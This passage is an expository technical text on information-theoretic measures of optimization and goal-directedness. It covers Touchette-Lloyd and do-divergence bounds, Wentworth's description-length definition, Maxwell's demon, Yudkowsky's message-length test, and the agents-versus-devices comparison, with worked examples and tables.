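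Suppose X is a fair bit, the action copies it, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they differ. Y is then always 0, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, and the copy has 1 bit of mutual information with X. A blind policy can't lower the entropy, because any fixed action makes Y either X or its opposite, and choosing the action at random doesn't help. B is therefore 0, and both sides of the inequality equal 1 bit. If the copy is wrong one time in ten, both sides equal 0.531 bits.

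*Proof Explained*, a post for readers interested in agency, goes through the proof:

1. Group all the runs by the action taken. The runs with action a have their own distribution of starting states, with entropy H(X | A = a).
2. Within this group the action never varies, so the result is what a blind policy that always picks a would get from the group's starting distribution. The entropy within the group falls by at most B.
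3. Averaging over the groups gives H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ B.
4. Knowing the action can't raise the average entropy of Y, so H(Y | A) ≤ H(Y), and therefore H(X | A) − H(Y) ≤ B.
5. Adding I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A) to both sides gives the theorem.

### How much knowledge the theorem detects

The same post tests the theorem on a guessing game. A computer picks a string of five binary digits, and a player enters a guess. The computer outputs 00000 if the guess is right and the string it picked if the guess is wrong. For this game B is 1 bit. If the computer is equally likely to pick 00000 or 11111, a blind player reaches B by always guessing 11111, because the output is then 00000 in both cases.

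If a player sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last, and all 32 strings are equally likely, the output has an entropy of 2.83 bits, 2.17 fewer than the original 5. The theorem requires at least 1.17 bits of knowledge for this reduction, although the player's guesses contain 4. Changing the starting strings or the rules can give a better estimate of the player's knowledge. In the harsh version of the game, a wrong guess makes the computer randomly output one of the 31 strings other than 00000.

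| Version | Starting strings | Entropy removed | B | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All 32 | 2.17 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Original | The 16 that end in 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Harsh | All 32 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Harsh | The 16 that end in 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The player has 4 bits of mutual information with the string in every row, but only the last row reveals all of them.

The inequality would be false if we compared the player only with blind policies that have the same starting distribution, although that comparison is more natural. In the last row, the best such policy guesses a string that can't be right, and the entropy still rises from 4 bits to 4.95, so B would be −0.95. The inequality would then imply that a player who knows 4 bits can remove at most 3.05, but this player removes 4. The proof needs the wider definition of B because the groups in step 2 can start from distributions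 very different from the overall one.

Knowledge also doesn't guarantee success. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of mutual information with the string but removes no entropy. If the computer outputs 00000 whatever the player enters, B is 5 bits, so the theorem never requires the player to know anything about the string.

### Why the theorem does not carry over to description length

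We would apply the theorem to Wentworth's definition by replacing each entropy with an average description length. If the goal model M2 gives 0 a probability of 7/8 and 1 a probability of 1/8, then 0 takes 0.19 bits to describe and 1 takes 3. In the exclusive-or example, the fair bit X takes 1.60 bits on average and Y, which is always 0, takes 0.19. Copying the bit therefore shortens the average description by 1.40 bits with only 1 bit of knowledge.

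A blind policy does even better if it can choose its starting distribution. It sets X to 1 with certainty and always takes action 1, so Y = 0, which saves 2.81 bits. With B = 2.81, the inequality holds for every policy, but it never requires a policy to have any knowledge.

The same thing happens for every goal model and every set of dynamics. A policy's average saving is a weighted average of the savings for each pair of a starting state and an action, so it can't exceed the saving for the best pair. A blind policy can achieve that saving by starting in the pair's state and always taking its action, so no policy can beat the blind maximum. Entropy doesn't average in this way, since a mixture of two different states has an entropy above zero even when each state alone has zero entropy.

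The saving is the fall in entropy plus the fall in KL divergence from M2, which in this example is 1 bit plus 0.40 bits. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem still limits the fall in entropy, but not the fall in KL divergence. The builders who know that the lumber is on the left get their whole saving from the fall in KL divergence. They can go from 3 bits to 1 by following a fixed plan, with no mutual information between their actions and the state, because a state known with certainty has zero entropy.

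When the starting distribution is fixed, a policy again needs knowledge to shorten the description, but one bit of knowledge can save more than one bit of description. If X is fair, every blind policy leaves Y fair and saves nothing. One bit of knowledge saves 1.40 bits under the goal model above, and 4.98 bits if M2 gives 0 a probability of 0.999. Both goal models come from the same preference for 0, so the difference reflects the arbitrary scale α.

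*Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* suggested extending the theorem to changes in utility or to several time steps as a project for applicants. *Proof Explained* also lists the expected-utility version as unfinished work.

### A version for matching a goal distribution

In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail proved a related theorem about KL divergence from a goal. For each starting state, let q be the goal distribution over outcomes and p the distribution the policy produces. The policy's loss is KL(q‖p), averaged over the starting states. This puts the goal first, the reverse of the order in Wentworth's decomposition. The loss is therefore infinite if the goal gives positive probability to an outcome that the policy never produces.

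The theorem compares the policy with a blurred copy of itself, which takes each action just as often overall but ignores the state:

I(X; A) ≥ (loss of the blurred copy) − (loss of the policy) − correction

The correction disappears when the policy's loss is zero. The best blind policy's loss is no greater than the blurred copy's, so the inequality also holds when the best blind policy replaces the blurred copy. The full theorem also allows the comparison policy to see part of the state.

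The case of zero loss, where the policy matches the goal perfectly, has a short proof. In any given state, the policy and its blurred copy choose actions with different probabilities, but the same dynamics turn those actions into outcomes. By the **data-processing inequality**, passing two distributions through the same process can't increase the KL divergence between them, so the outcomes diverge by at most as much as the actions do. Averaged over states, the divergence between the actions is exactly I(X; A). Because the policy matches the goal, the divergence between the outcomes is the blurred copy's loss, so that loss can't exceed I(X; A).

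To illustrate the correction, suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. Its goal is to go out with the umbrella when it rains and without it when it doesn't. The best blind policy takes the umbrella at random on half the days. This succeeds half the time in either weather, so its loss is 1 bit. A policy that always succeeds must therefore have at least 1 bit of mutual information with the weather.

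Suppose a policy succeeds on 99% of days, for a loss of 0.014 bits. Without the correction, the theorem would require 0.986 bits of knowledge. But an agent that brings the wrong equipment one day in a hundred has only 0.919 bits, the same as Shannon's channel that flips one digit in a hundred. The correction has to cover at least the 0.066-bit difference. It is unavoidable because KL divergences don't add up like distances. The divergence from the goal to the blurred copy can be greater than the divergence from the goal to the policy plus that from the policy to the blurred copy.

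In this example, the Touchette-Lloyd theorem does not require the agent to know anything. An agent that always stays at home always fails, so entropy falls from 1 bit for the weather to 0 for the outcome. The careful agent removes only 0.919 bits. Under the newer theorem, a blind policy gets no credit for making failure certain.

Its baseline is also easier to calculate, because it uses the actual starting distribution instead of searching through all possible ones. The calculation starts with a policy that picks every action equally often, then repeatedly raises the probabilities of the actions that produce the desired outcomes more often than the current mixture does. For example, a policy might have to label pictures, half of cats and half of dogs, by answering "cat", answering "dog", or accepting an existing label that is right 99% of the time. The probability of accepting the label rises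 from 0.33 to 0.50 in the first round and to 0.66 in the second, and eventually approaches 1.

Accepting the label loses only 0.014 bits, so the theorem requires at least that much mutual information for a policy that is always right. Such a policy needs a full bit because it can never rely on the existing label, which means the bound is correct but accounts for very little of the policy's knowledge.

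The goal distribution can also be spread over several options. A poker player with a strong but beatable hand should sometimes raise, call or fold, because opponents can exploit anyone who always does the same thing. The theorem therefore suits optimizers that try to match a distribution, like the divergence-minimizing agents in neuroscience, better than it suits Wentworth's optimizers.

### A 50-bit password and a million-bit channel

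In 2023 Wentworth conjectured that observing N more bits lets a system perform at most N more bits of optimization. Here he measured optimization by mutual information rather than description length. In his setup, the system receives a random goal and chooses its action based on the goal and its observations. The bits of optimization are the largest mutual information between the goal and the outcome that any rule for choosing the action can create. They measure how many different outcomes the system can bring about on demand, just as a channel's capacity measures how many messages it can carry.

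The exclusive-or example fits the conjecture. A system that observes X can set Y to either 0 or 1, which is 1 bit of optimization. If it can't observe X, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the system does, so it achieves 0 bits.

Wentworth then refuted the conjecture himself, with the help of a reader's attempts at a counterexample. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password, but outputs 0 if the password is wrong. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds once in 2^50 tries, so the channel carries about a billionth of a bit on average, while a sender who knows it can transmit the whole million. Observing the 50-bit password therefore adds a million bits of optimization.

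In this example, each further bit of the password the sender knows doubles both the chance of being right and the average number of bits transmitted. Wentworth took this as a sign that optimization can grow exponentially with observation. In the exclusive-or example, however, one bit of observation raises the optimization from zero, so the growth isn't always a multiplication.

One objection is that the sender has to know much more than the password, including where the lock is, what it controls and where the message will go. Suppose the world is about four million bits long, so specifying a position takes 22 bits, and each step of the lock's operation involves four positions. Writing out a million steps then takes 88 million bits, far more than the million bits of optimization. But if the positions follow one another in order, a short program of about 108 bits can repeat a single instruction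 a million times. The objection therefore rules out large gains only in worlds without regular laws. In a regular world, a little knowledge can still be enough, provided someone has already built the lock.

### The do-divergence bound

A different way of counting does give a limit of one bit per bit. The **do-divergence theorem** compares the outcomes of a policy with those of the same actions taken blindly. Let p be the distribution of outcomes when the actions depend on the observations O, and let p_blind be the distribution when an intervention chooses each action as often as before but independently of O. Then

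KL(p‖p_blind) ≤ I(A; O)

The name comes from "do", the usual notation for an intervention in a causal model. In the proof, the mutual information between actions and observations is the KL divergence between their joint distribution under the policy and the distribution that treats them as independent. The same dynamics turn both distributions into distributions over outcomes, and by the data-processing inequality this can't increase the divergence.

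The theorem was meant to apply to **Maxwell's demon**, a thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell in which a demon controls a tiny door in a wall dividing a container of gas. The demon opens the door for molecules approaching from the left and closes it for those from the right, until all the molecules are on the right. If the demon moved the door in the same way without looking, each molecule would be equally likely to end up on either side. All n molecules would then end up on the right with probability 2^-n, compared with 1 when the demon looks, so the KL divergence is n bits. To sort 100 molecules, the demon therefore needs at least 100 bits of mutual information between its actions and its observations.

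For the password, the theorem gives 50 bits, regardless of the message's length. With a randomly chosen password, the same message gets through with probability 2^−50, and the divergence between certain success and this chance of success is 50 bits.

Entropy gives another count. If the channel overwrites a register of a million random binary digits with the sender's message, the register's entropy falls by a million bits, even though the sender knows only 50. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem permits this because B is already at least a million bits, since a blind policy can start from a distribution in which the password is certain and only the register is random.

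| What is counted | With the password | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes the sender can choose between | 1,000,000 bits | No limit of one bit per bit known |
| Divergence from the same actions taken blindly | 50 bits | The bits known |
| Fall in the register's entropy | 1,000,000 bits | B plus the bits known |

The results don't conflict, because a password gives a wide choice of outcomes while success remains no more improbable than guessing it. The do-divergence count is closest to measures of optimization that use a baseline, which in this case is blind action. Unlike the bits saved in Wentworth's code, the count doesn't depend on a utility function or its scale.

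We can use the do-divergence theorem to find the least knowledge that a given saving in description length requires in the exclusive-or example, where every blind policy leaves Y fair. If Y is 1 with probability e, its divergence from a fair bit is 1 minus its entropy, and its average description takes 0.19 + 2.81e bits under the goal model with probabilities 7/8 and 1/8. The shortest possible averages are:

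| Bits known about X | Average description length of Y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 |
| 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.19 |

A policy reaches each of these limits by copying X with the right error rate. The first 0.13 bits of knowledge shorten the description by 0.60 bits, while the last half bit shortens it by only 0.31. Knowledge therefore limits how much the description can be shortened once the starting distribution is fixed, but the reduction per bit of knowledge changes as knowledge increases and depends on the goal model.

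### Optimization at a distance

Most goals concern things far from the optimizer's own actions. In 2022, Wentworth represented this distance with nested boundaries around the optimizer, called **Markov blankets**. Anything inside a boundary can affect the world outside only through the variables on the boundary.

In this picture, if bits of optimization measure the KL divergence from what would have happened without the optimizer, they can be lost but never gained as influence moves outward from one boundary to the next. The data-processing inequality applies at each stage because the rules that carry the influence are the same with and without the optimizer.

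Suppose someone turns on a switch that would otherwise be on or off with equal probability. The divergence at the switch is 1 bit. If a chain of relays passes the setting along and each relay reverses it one time in ten, the divergence is 0.53 bits after one relay, 0.32 after two, 0.20 after three and 0.008 after ten. A more reliable chain would lose less, but no chain could raise the divergence above 1 bit.

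This loss doesn't apply to description length, because each boundary has its own variables and its own code. The code at the switch may give "on" and "off" the same length, so turning the switch on saves nothing there. But if the last relay starts a machine that protects a house, the saving at the house may be large.

Distance matters for the theory of agency because a system is less likely to influence remote things by accident. Wentworth and others hoped to prove that a system with such influence must have a particular internal structure.

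### The bounty for world models

In 2022 Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof of such a theorem. It had to show that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small part of their state space very likely contains a model of the world and a search process. Kwa also accepted a disproof, if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement, and promised proportional rewards for partial progress. The prize was set to shrink to zero over about 12 months, so it expired in 2023, apparently without being awarded.

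Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) explains what a solution would have to prove. It defines a search process as a part of the system that receives a goal and returns a plan, and a world model as a part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each part must interact with the rest of the system only in these ways. Wentworth gives no credit for proving only that a system behaves as if it had such parts, or for a theorem that assumes the environment has no hidden state.

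By that standard, none of the theorems about mutual information is a solution. They show that an optimizer's actions must depend on the state, but a thermostat's actions also depend on the temperature.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, measured knowledge of how the world works instead of knowledge of its current state. Their environment has n states and m actions. The probabilities of moving between states under each action are unknown, and all possible sets of probabilities are equally plausible at first. They proved that, for any non-constant reward function, an optimal deterministic policy conveys exactly n log2 m bits about the environment. There are m^n deterministic policies, and each is equally likely to be the best because the actions' names carry no information. Learning which one is best therefore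 provides log2(m^n) bits, which equals n log2 m.

With 10 states and 4 actions, this comes to 20 bits. The environment has 360 independent transition probabilities (10 states times 4 actions times 9 free numbers each), so the policy gives only a very rough idea of it. A plain list of one action per state would also contain all 20 bits, without any model or search. The policy of an agent that can reach many different goals contains much more information. An observer can calculate approximate transition probabilities from it, and the approximation improves with the agent's performance and the complexity of its goals.

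In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studied uncertain environments in which an agent has to remember what it has seen. He proved that an agent with low average regret, meaning a small average shortfall from the best possible performance, must have a world model and a memory that works like a set of beliefs. Earlier results had only shown that an optimal controller can use these. Nayebi assumes that the agent performs well on tasks, not that it steers far-away parts of the world, as in Kwa's version.

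Readers of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* proposed several systems that seem to meet Kwa's premise without containing a model, such as a virus that makes distant people cough and a nuclear bomb that flattens everything for miles. One reader answered that the bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings, and that a virus that doesn't evolve will eventually encounter immunity or a vaccine. An evolving virus population is a harder case, because natural selection adapts to the world but has no obvious place where it stores a model or makes a plan.

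Another reader described a program whose model and search can't be separated. It repeatedly samples possible world models, scores each against its observations, and improves its plan slightly according to each model's score. In the long run it should reach the same plan as an agent that first works out a complete set of beliefs, but it never stores those beliefs. The program needs more computation than an agent with separate parts, so the reader suggested proving instead that the most efficient optimizers must keep their model and search separate.

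### Three ways to lower a system's entropy

At the microscopic level, the laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state. If the system has four equally probable states, it will still have four later, and its entropy will still be 2 bits. Flint's picture of many starting states leading to a few end states therefore can't be true of the whole universe in full detail. In coarser descriptions, which group many microscopic states together, total entropy tends to rise, according to the second law of thermodynamics.

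An optimizer can lower the entropy of a part, but not of the whole. Daniel C, a LessWrong writer who works on thermodynamics with Aram Ebtekar, distinguishes three ways to do this. The table shows the simplest case of each, where the system is one random bit and the total entropy stays at 1 bit.

| Way | System | Optimizer's memory | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
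| New records in memory | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Existing mutual information | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

When the optimizer gives off waste heat, it swaps the system's random bit for a bit from the surroundings that is certain to be 0. A refrigerator does this on a large scale when it cools food and warms the kitchen.

Maxwell's demon uses up memory as it sorts a gas. A molecule on the right may have started there, or the demon may have let it through from the left. Both histories leave the gas in the same arrangement, so, because the physics is reversible, the demon's memory must record the difference between them. The memory's entropy rises by at least as much as the gas's entropy falls. A demon that fills 60 of its 100 free bits of memory has room for only 40 more, unless the records have a pattern that lets it compress them.

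The last row describes an optimizer whose memory already contains a copy of the system's bit. Each bit has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the pair, because the two are always equal. Replacing the system's bit with the exclusive-or of the two makes it 0 and leaves the memory unchanged. This repeats the first example of the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, with the memory as the action. The step is reversible, because taking the exclusive-or a second time restores the original bit, and it raises no entropy anywhere. However, the optimizer had already used up a clean bit of memory when it made the copy. Daniel C points out that the demon's work can be divided into the same two steps, copying first and sorting afterwards.

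### Landauer's bound

To use a full memory again, the demon has to clear it. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a random bit releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 20 degrees Celsius, this is 2.8 × 10^−21 joules per bit. Clearing the demon's memory returns at least as much entropy to the surroundings as the demon removed from the gas, so the demon can't break the second law by working in cycles.

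Landauer reached this figure by assuming the second law and calculating how much heat erasure would have to release for the law to hold. The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton objected in 1999 that an argument that assumes the law can't then be used to defend it against Maxwell's demon. The do-divergence theorem avoids this circularity because its proof uses only probability theory, but for the same reason it doesn't give an amount of heat.

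The exchange can also run the other way, with an engine measuring some property of a gas and using the result to extract work from it. Touzo, Marsili and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal work extraction and the minimum description length principle*, used data compression to find a limit on this work. A universal code is designed for a whole family of distributions when the correct one is unknown, and its redundancy is the extra length this adds in the worst case. The engine's average work per cycle can't exceed kT times the redundancy of the best such code. For a large number of particles, it also can't exceed kT times half the entropy of the measurement. However, the codes in this result describe measurements accurately and don't express a goal.

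In the password example, reversibility also means that a message can't overwrite the random digits in the register, because many different registers would then end up the same. The message can only swap places with the digits, so a million random digits end up where the message used to be. The sender therefore needs a million clean digits to exchange, in addition to the 50-bit password that unlocks the exchange.

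### Entropy that is fixed for the whole and free for the part

Shortening a description by one bit does not require releasing a fixed amount of heat. If builders start with lumber that is certain to be on the left and finish with a house that is certain to be standing, they shorten the description by 2 bits. But the entropy of the site's four-state description is zero before and after, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum heat for this change. Even where the bound does apply, it is far too small to matter on a building site. Lifting a 10-kilogram beam by one metre takes 98 joules, which is the minimum energy for erasing about 3.5 × 10^22 bits.

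Wentworth had added variables to the state to keep its entropy fixed. Physical reversibility supports this idea, but only when the state includes everything. Suppose the owner of a system cares about one bit, S, and prefers it to be 0. The goal model gives S = 0 a probability of 3/4 and treats E, a bit of the surroundings, as equally likely to be 0 or 1. At first S is random and E is 0. The optimizer can leave both bits alone or swap their values.

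| | Leave alone | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| **S alone** | | |
| Entropy | 1 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the goal model | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Average description length | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| **S and E together** | | |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence from the goal model | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| Average description length | 2.21 | 1.42 |

As with the coin and the die, the option with the shorter description matches the goal model better for S and E together but worse for S alone. An owner who cares only about S has no reason to include E in the state, and physics does not require the entropy of S to stay fixed.

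## Choosing the model, and description length without a chosen model

Wentworth's definition counts a process as optimization if it shortens a system's description under a goal model, but it doesn't restrict who chooses the model or when. Suppose a storm scatters the lumber on a building site. An observer can record where every plank landed and then choose a goal model M2 that gives this arrangement a probability of 0.999. Under that model, the site takes 0.0014 bits to describe and any other arrangement takes at least 9.97 bits, so the storm counts as having optimized the site. By the same method, any process that ends in a new state counts as an optimizer. The equivalence with expected utility then gives the storm a utility function.

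### Counting the bits that state the goal

Yudkowsky suggested a remedy in *Measuring Optimization Power*, based on the minimum message length principle from statistics. A sender using a hypothesis must first transmit the hypothesis, then the data encoded using that hypothesis. The hypothesis is worth using only if it makes the whole message shorter. If the hypothesis posits a mind, the sender must state what the mind wants and how powerful it is.

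Suppose an observer checks a system with eight states 100 times and finds it in state 5 95 of those times. With codewords of equal length, each observation takes 3 bits. Under a goal model that gives state 5 a probability of 7/8 and divides the rest equally among the other seven states, each observation of state 5 takes 0.19 bits and each observation of any other state takes 5.81 bits. The sender also needs 3 bits to name the favoured state and some number of bits, say 20, to explain the form of the model.

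| Part of the message | One observation of state 5 | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a goal** | 3 | 300 |
| **With a goal** | | |
| Form of the model | 20 | 20 |
| Name of the favoured state | 3 | 3 |
| Observations | 0.2 | 47.3 |
| Total | 23.2 | 70.3 |

After one observation, including the goal makes the message 20 bits longer. After 100, it makes the message about 230 bits shorter. If 95% of the observations are of state 5 throughout, each saves 2.53 bits on average, so the message with the goal becomes the shorter one at about the tenth observation. Yudkowsky called the net saving an "epistemic profit". The 20 bits used to state the goal's form is an arbitrary figure, but the goal still shortens the message for 100 observations as long as stating its form takes fewer than 249 bits.

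An observer can still invent a goal that fits the record perfectly, such as wanting exactly these 100 states in this order. The observations then take no bits, but stating the goal takes 300 bits and describing the form of the model takes more, so the total is longer than the plain record. Describing the storm as an optimizer doesn't shorten the message either, because the goal has to list the position of every plank.

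The Kraft inequality also limits how often a code saves bits by luck. There are 2^300 possible records of 100 observations, and a code fixed beforehand can have codewords of 300 − k bits or fewer for at most 2^(300−k) of them. If the system moved completely at random, the chance of saving k bits or more would therefore be at most 2^−k.

### Goals and mechanisms

A large saving shows that the system has a regularity, but not that the regularity is a goal. "The system is in state 5 seven times out of eight" describes the same observations in the same number of bits without mentioning goals. Yudkowsky therefore added the condition that there be no equally good description that doesn't mention optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to come up heads doesn't improve the description.

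Disturbing the system can distinguish the two kinds of description. Suppose the eight states are rooms in a house, and the observations are sightings of a cat, nearly always in the room with the stove. A toy cat left there would produce much the same record. If the observer moves the cat to another room, a toy will stay in the new room, while a live cat will go back to the stove.

Returning isn't enough, because a marble on a sloping floor also returns to the lowest room, and the short rule "it rolls downhill" covers every starting point. But suppose the observer also closes different doors each time, and the cat always takes the shortest open route. If each route has three turns, each with four possible directions, writing one down takes 6 bits. A list of the routes for 16 arrangements of the doors takes 96 bits and doesn't cover a seventeenth. Describing the goal still takes 23 bits, and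 anyone with a plan of the house can use the goal to work out the route for a new arrangement. Yudkowsky's rule is that describing a system as an optimizer works better when disturbances make the intermediate steps unpredictable in detail but leave a narrow final outcome predictable.

He stressed that this condition concerns the observer's knowledge more than the system. A powerful enough mind might predict people from the moving parts of their brains, without referring to their goals. Saying that the cat obeys the laws of physics doesn't give a shorter description than stating its goal, because predicting its route from those laws also requires the state of every particle in the cat, which takes far more than 23 bits to describe.

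### Compressing the world and compressing behaviour

Wentworth's definition and the message-length test both count bits. Under the definition, an optimizer changes the world so that the world's state becomes shorter to describe under a fixed goal model. In the test, the observer instead tries out different goals to see whether one of them shortens the description of a fixed record of what happened.

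The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose builders choose the best plan every morning, and a flood then wrecks the house. The goal of building a house shortens the record of their choices, but the wrecked site takes more bits to describe under M2. If a landslip happens to fill a ditch that the owner wanted to fill, the description of the state gets shorter, but no goal helps to predict the landslip.

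### Goal-directedness as a gain in prediction

MacDermott and colleagues' measure belongs to the second kind, since it scores a system by how much a utility function improves predictions of the system's decisions. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict it. He called this way of explaining a system the "intentional stance".

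Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or the right end, each with probability 1/2. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Its direction is the decision, and the supposed goal is to get the cheese.

As with the foreman who chose between two plans, an adjustable number α stands for the mouse's level of skill. The model for each α is the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill. For a single decision d between n options in situation s, the score is

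max over α of E[log2 p_α(d | s)] + log2 n

where p_α(d | s) is proportional to 2 raised to the power of α times the expected utility of d. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the paper's natural logarithms. The score is 0 for any goal that the decision can't affect.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as a mouse that always finds it, because α can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accepted this because consistent failure isn't accidental either, but they noted that the score could be made negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

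If the system's goal is unknown, its score is the highest that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. For the mouse, only three utility functions matter: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and indifference. Naming one of the three takes 1.58 bits. By Yudkowsky's standard, a mouse that always finds the cheese must therefore find it twice before the goal saves more bits than it takes to name, without counting the bits for the form of the model. The measure doesn't subtract the bits used to name the goal.

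To test the method, MacDermott and colleagues used CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top edge, while a wind sometimes pushes it upward. In one experiment, they made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four and scored the best possible agent for each size. They also trained a small neural network to find a utility function that predicted the agent better than the actual reward did. The scores are in natural-logarithm units of 1.44 bits each:

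| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal gives weaker evidence because more ways of behaving achieve it. The score does rise slightly between three squares and four, however. The other column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the actual reward does. In the top row, the network did worse than the actual reward, probably because its search didn't find the best utility function, which can happen because the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

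In another experiment, agents sometimes took a random step instead of the best one. With random steps one time in ten, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the utility function found. With random steps half the time, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9. The low scores for the actual reward may come from the model of imperfect agents, which assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas these agents were just as likely to take a random step next to the cliff as anywhere else.

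A goal can again be fitted after the fact if the utility function may refer to the system's own actions. For any deterministic system, one can then write a utility function that rewards exactly what it does, which gives it the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore considered it uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces. They propose using variables other than the actions, such as the position on the grid, and mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative. The observer must still choose the variables, and if that choice omits what the system cares about, a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

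The score also depends on the situations in which the system has been observed. Two agents that differ only in their first move can spend the rest of their time in different parts of the grid and get very different scores. *Discovering Agents*, an earlier method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, resembles the closed-door experiment because it tests whether a system adapts when its environment starts to work differently. But it gives only a yes or no, and the answer for the same mouse depends on which variables the user labels as "mechanisms".

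### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals directly with mechanical descriptions, as Yudkowsky's further condition requires. It describes a system as a "device" by giving its outputs as a function of its inputs, or as an "agent" by giving the function it optimizes. Starting with equal probabilities for the two descriptions, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate which is more likely given the system's behaviour.

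Three of Dennett's examples show the idea. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Describing the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. This network reacts to the board without searching ahead, so a system can count as an agent by this standard without planning.

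For their experiments, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a grid containing walls and four balloons of different colours. A device chose its next move from its last move and the contents of the square in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of square, this makes 24 situations and 4^24 possible devices without randomness. An agent headed for one of the four balloons, with some rate of mistakes. The table converts their results into description lengths in bits:

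| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turning at each wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| 100 random steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds, so the straight path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The slow path to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there.

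For the random steps, the calculation gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device. But listing the 100 moves takes 200 bits, less than either description, so by the message-length test neither description is worth using. The method can't reject both because it always divides the probability between devices and agents.

Another path went toward the magenta balloon and then turned back to the green one. Describing it took 93.0 bits when it was modelled as the path of a device and 132.9 as that of an agent with a fixed goal, but only 43.7 as that of an agent that could change its goal. Allowing changes makes it easier to fit goals to behaviour, so the model gives a change at any given step a low probability, which means each change adds bits to the description.

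The comparison becomes much weaker if devices can be arbitrary computer programs. A program that combines a general planner with the goal "reach the magenta balloon" is a device that behaves exactly like the agent. It is longer than the goal by the length of the planner, which is the same for every goal. A description using a goal can therefore be shorter than one using the best device by at most a fixed number of bits, however much behaviour the observer records.

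Conversely, any program becomes a goal if we add "get 1 util for doing what this program does, and 0 otherwise". Such a goal is as long as the program it copies, whereas "win at Go" is far shorter than AlphaGo's list of numbers. Finding a goal that fits is therefore uninformative by itself, and the useful comparison is between the length of the goal and the length of a mechanical description that doesn't contain a planner.

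Orseau and colleagues considered penalizing devices for computing time as well as length, which would heavily penalize a device with a built-in planner. But their framework doesn't count the computing time agents spend planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggested counting the length of each goal twice. They acknowledged that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power, and they call the definition "relative" in their subtitle.

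*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out the limits of judging goals by behaviour alone. In principle, behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything relevant, the agent maximizes utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. It also describes a measure, published by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2025, that accounts for a system's capabilities. By that measure, goal-directedness in language models is distinct from performance and carries over between tasks.

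### A code that nobody has to fit

Instead of charging for each goal model, we might replace M2 with a single code for everything. The **Kolmogorov complexity** K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable interpreter. If no valid program is the beginning of another, the programs form a prefix code, and the Kraft inequality holds:

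Σ 2^−K(x) ≤ 1

So K(x) is a description length in which the weight 2^−K(x) replaces a chosen probability. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a program can print it using a short loop and about 20 bits for the number of repetitions. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, since at most one string in 2^k has a program k or more bits shorter than itself.

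The connection with the message-length test is close. For any distribution M that a program can compute,

K(x) ≤ K(M) + log2 [1/M(x)] + c

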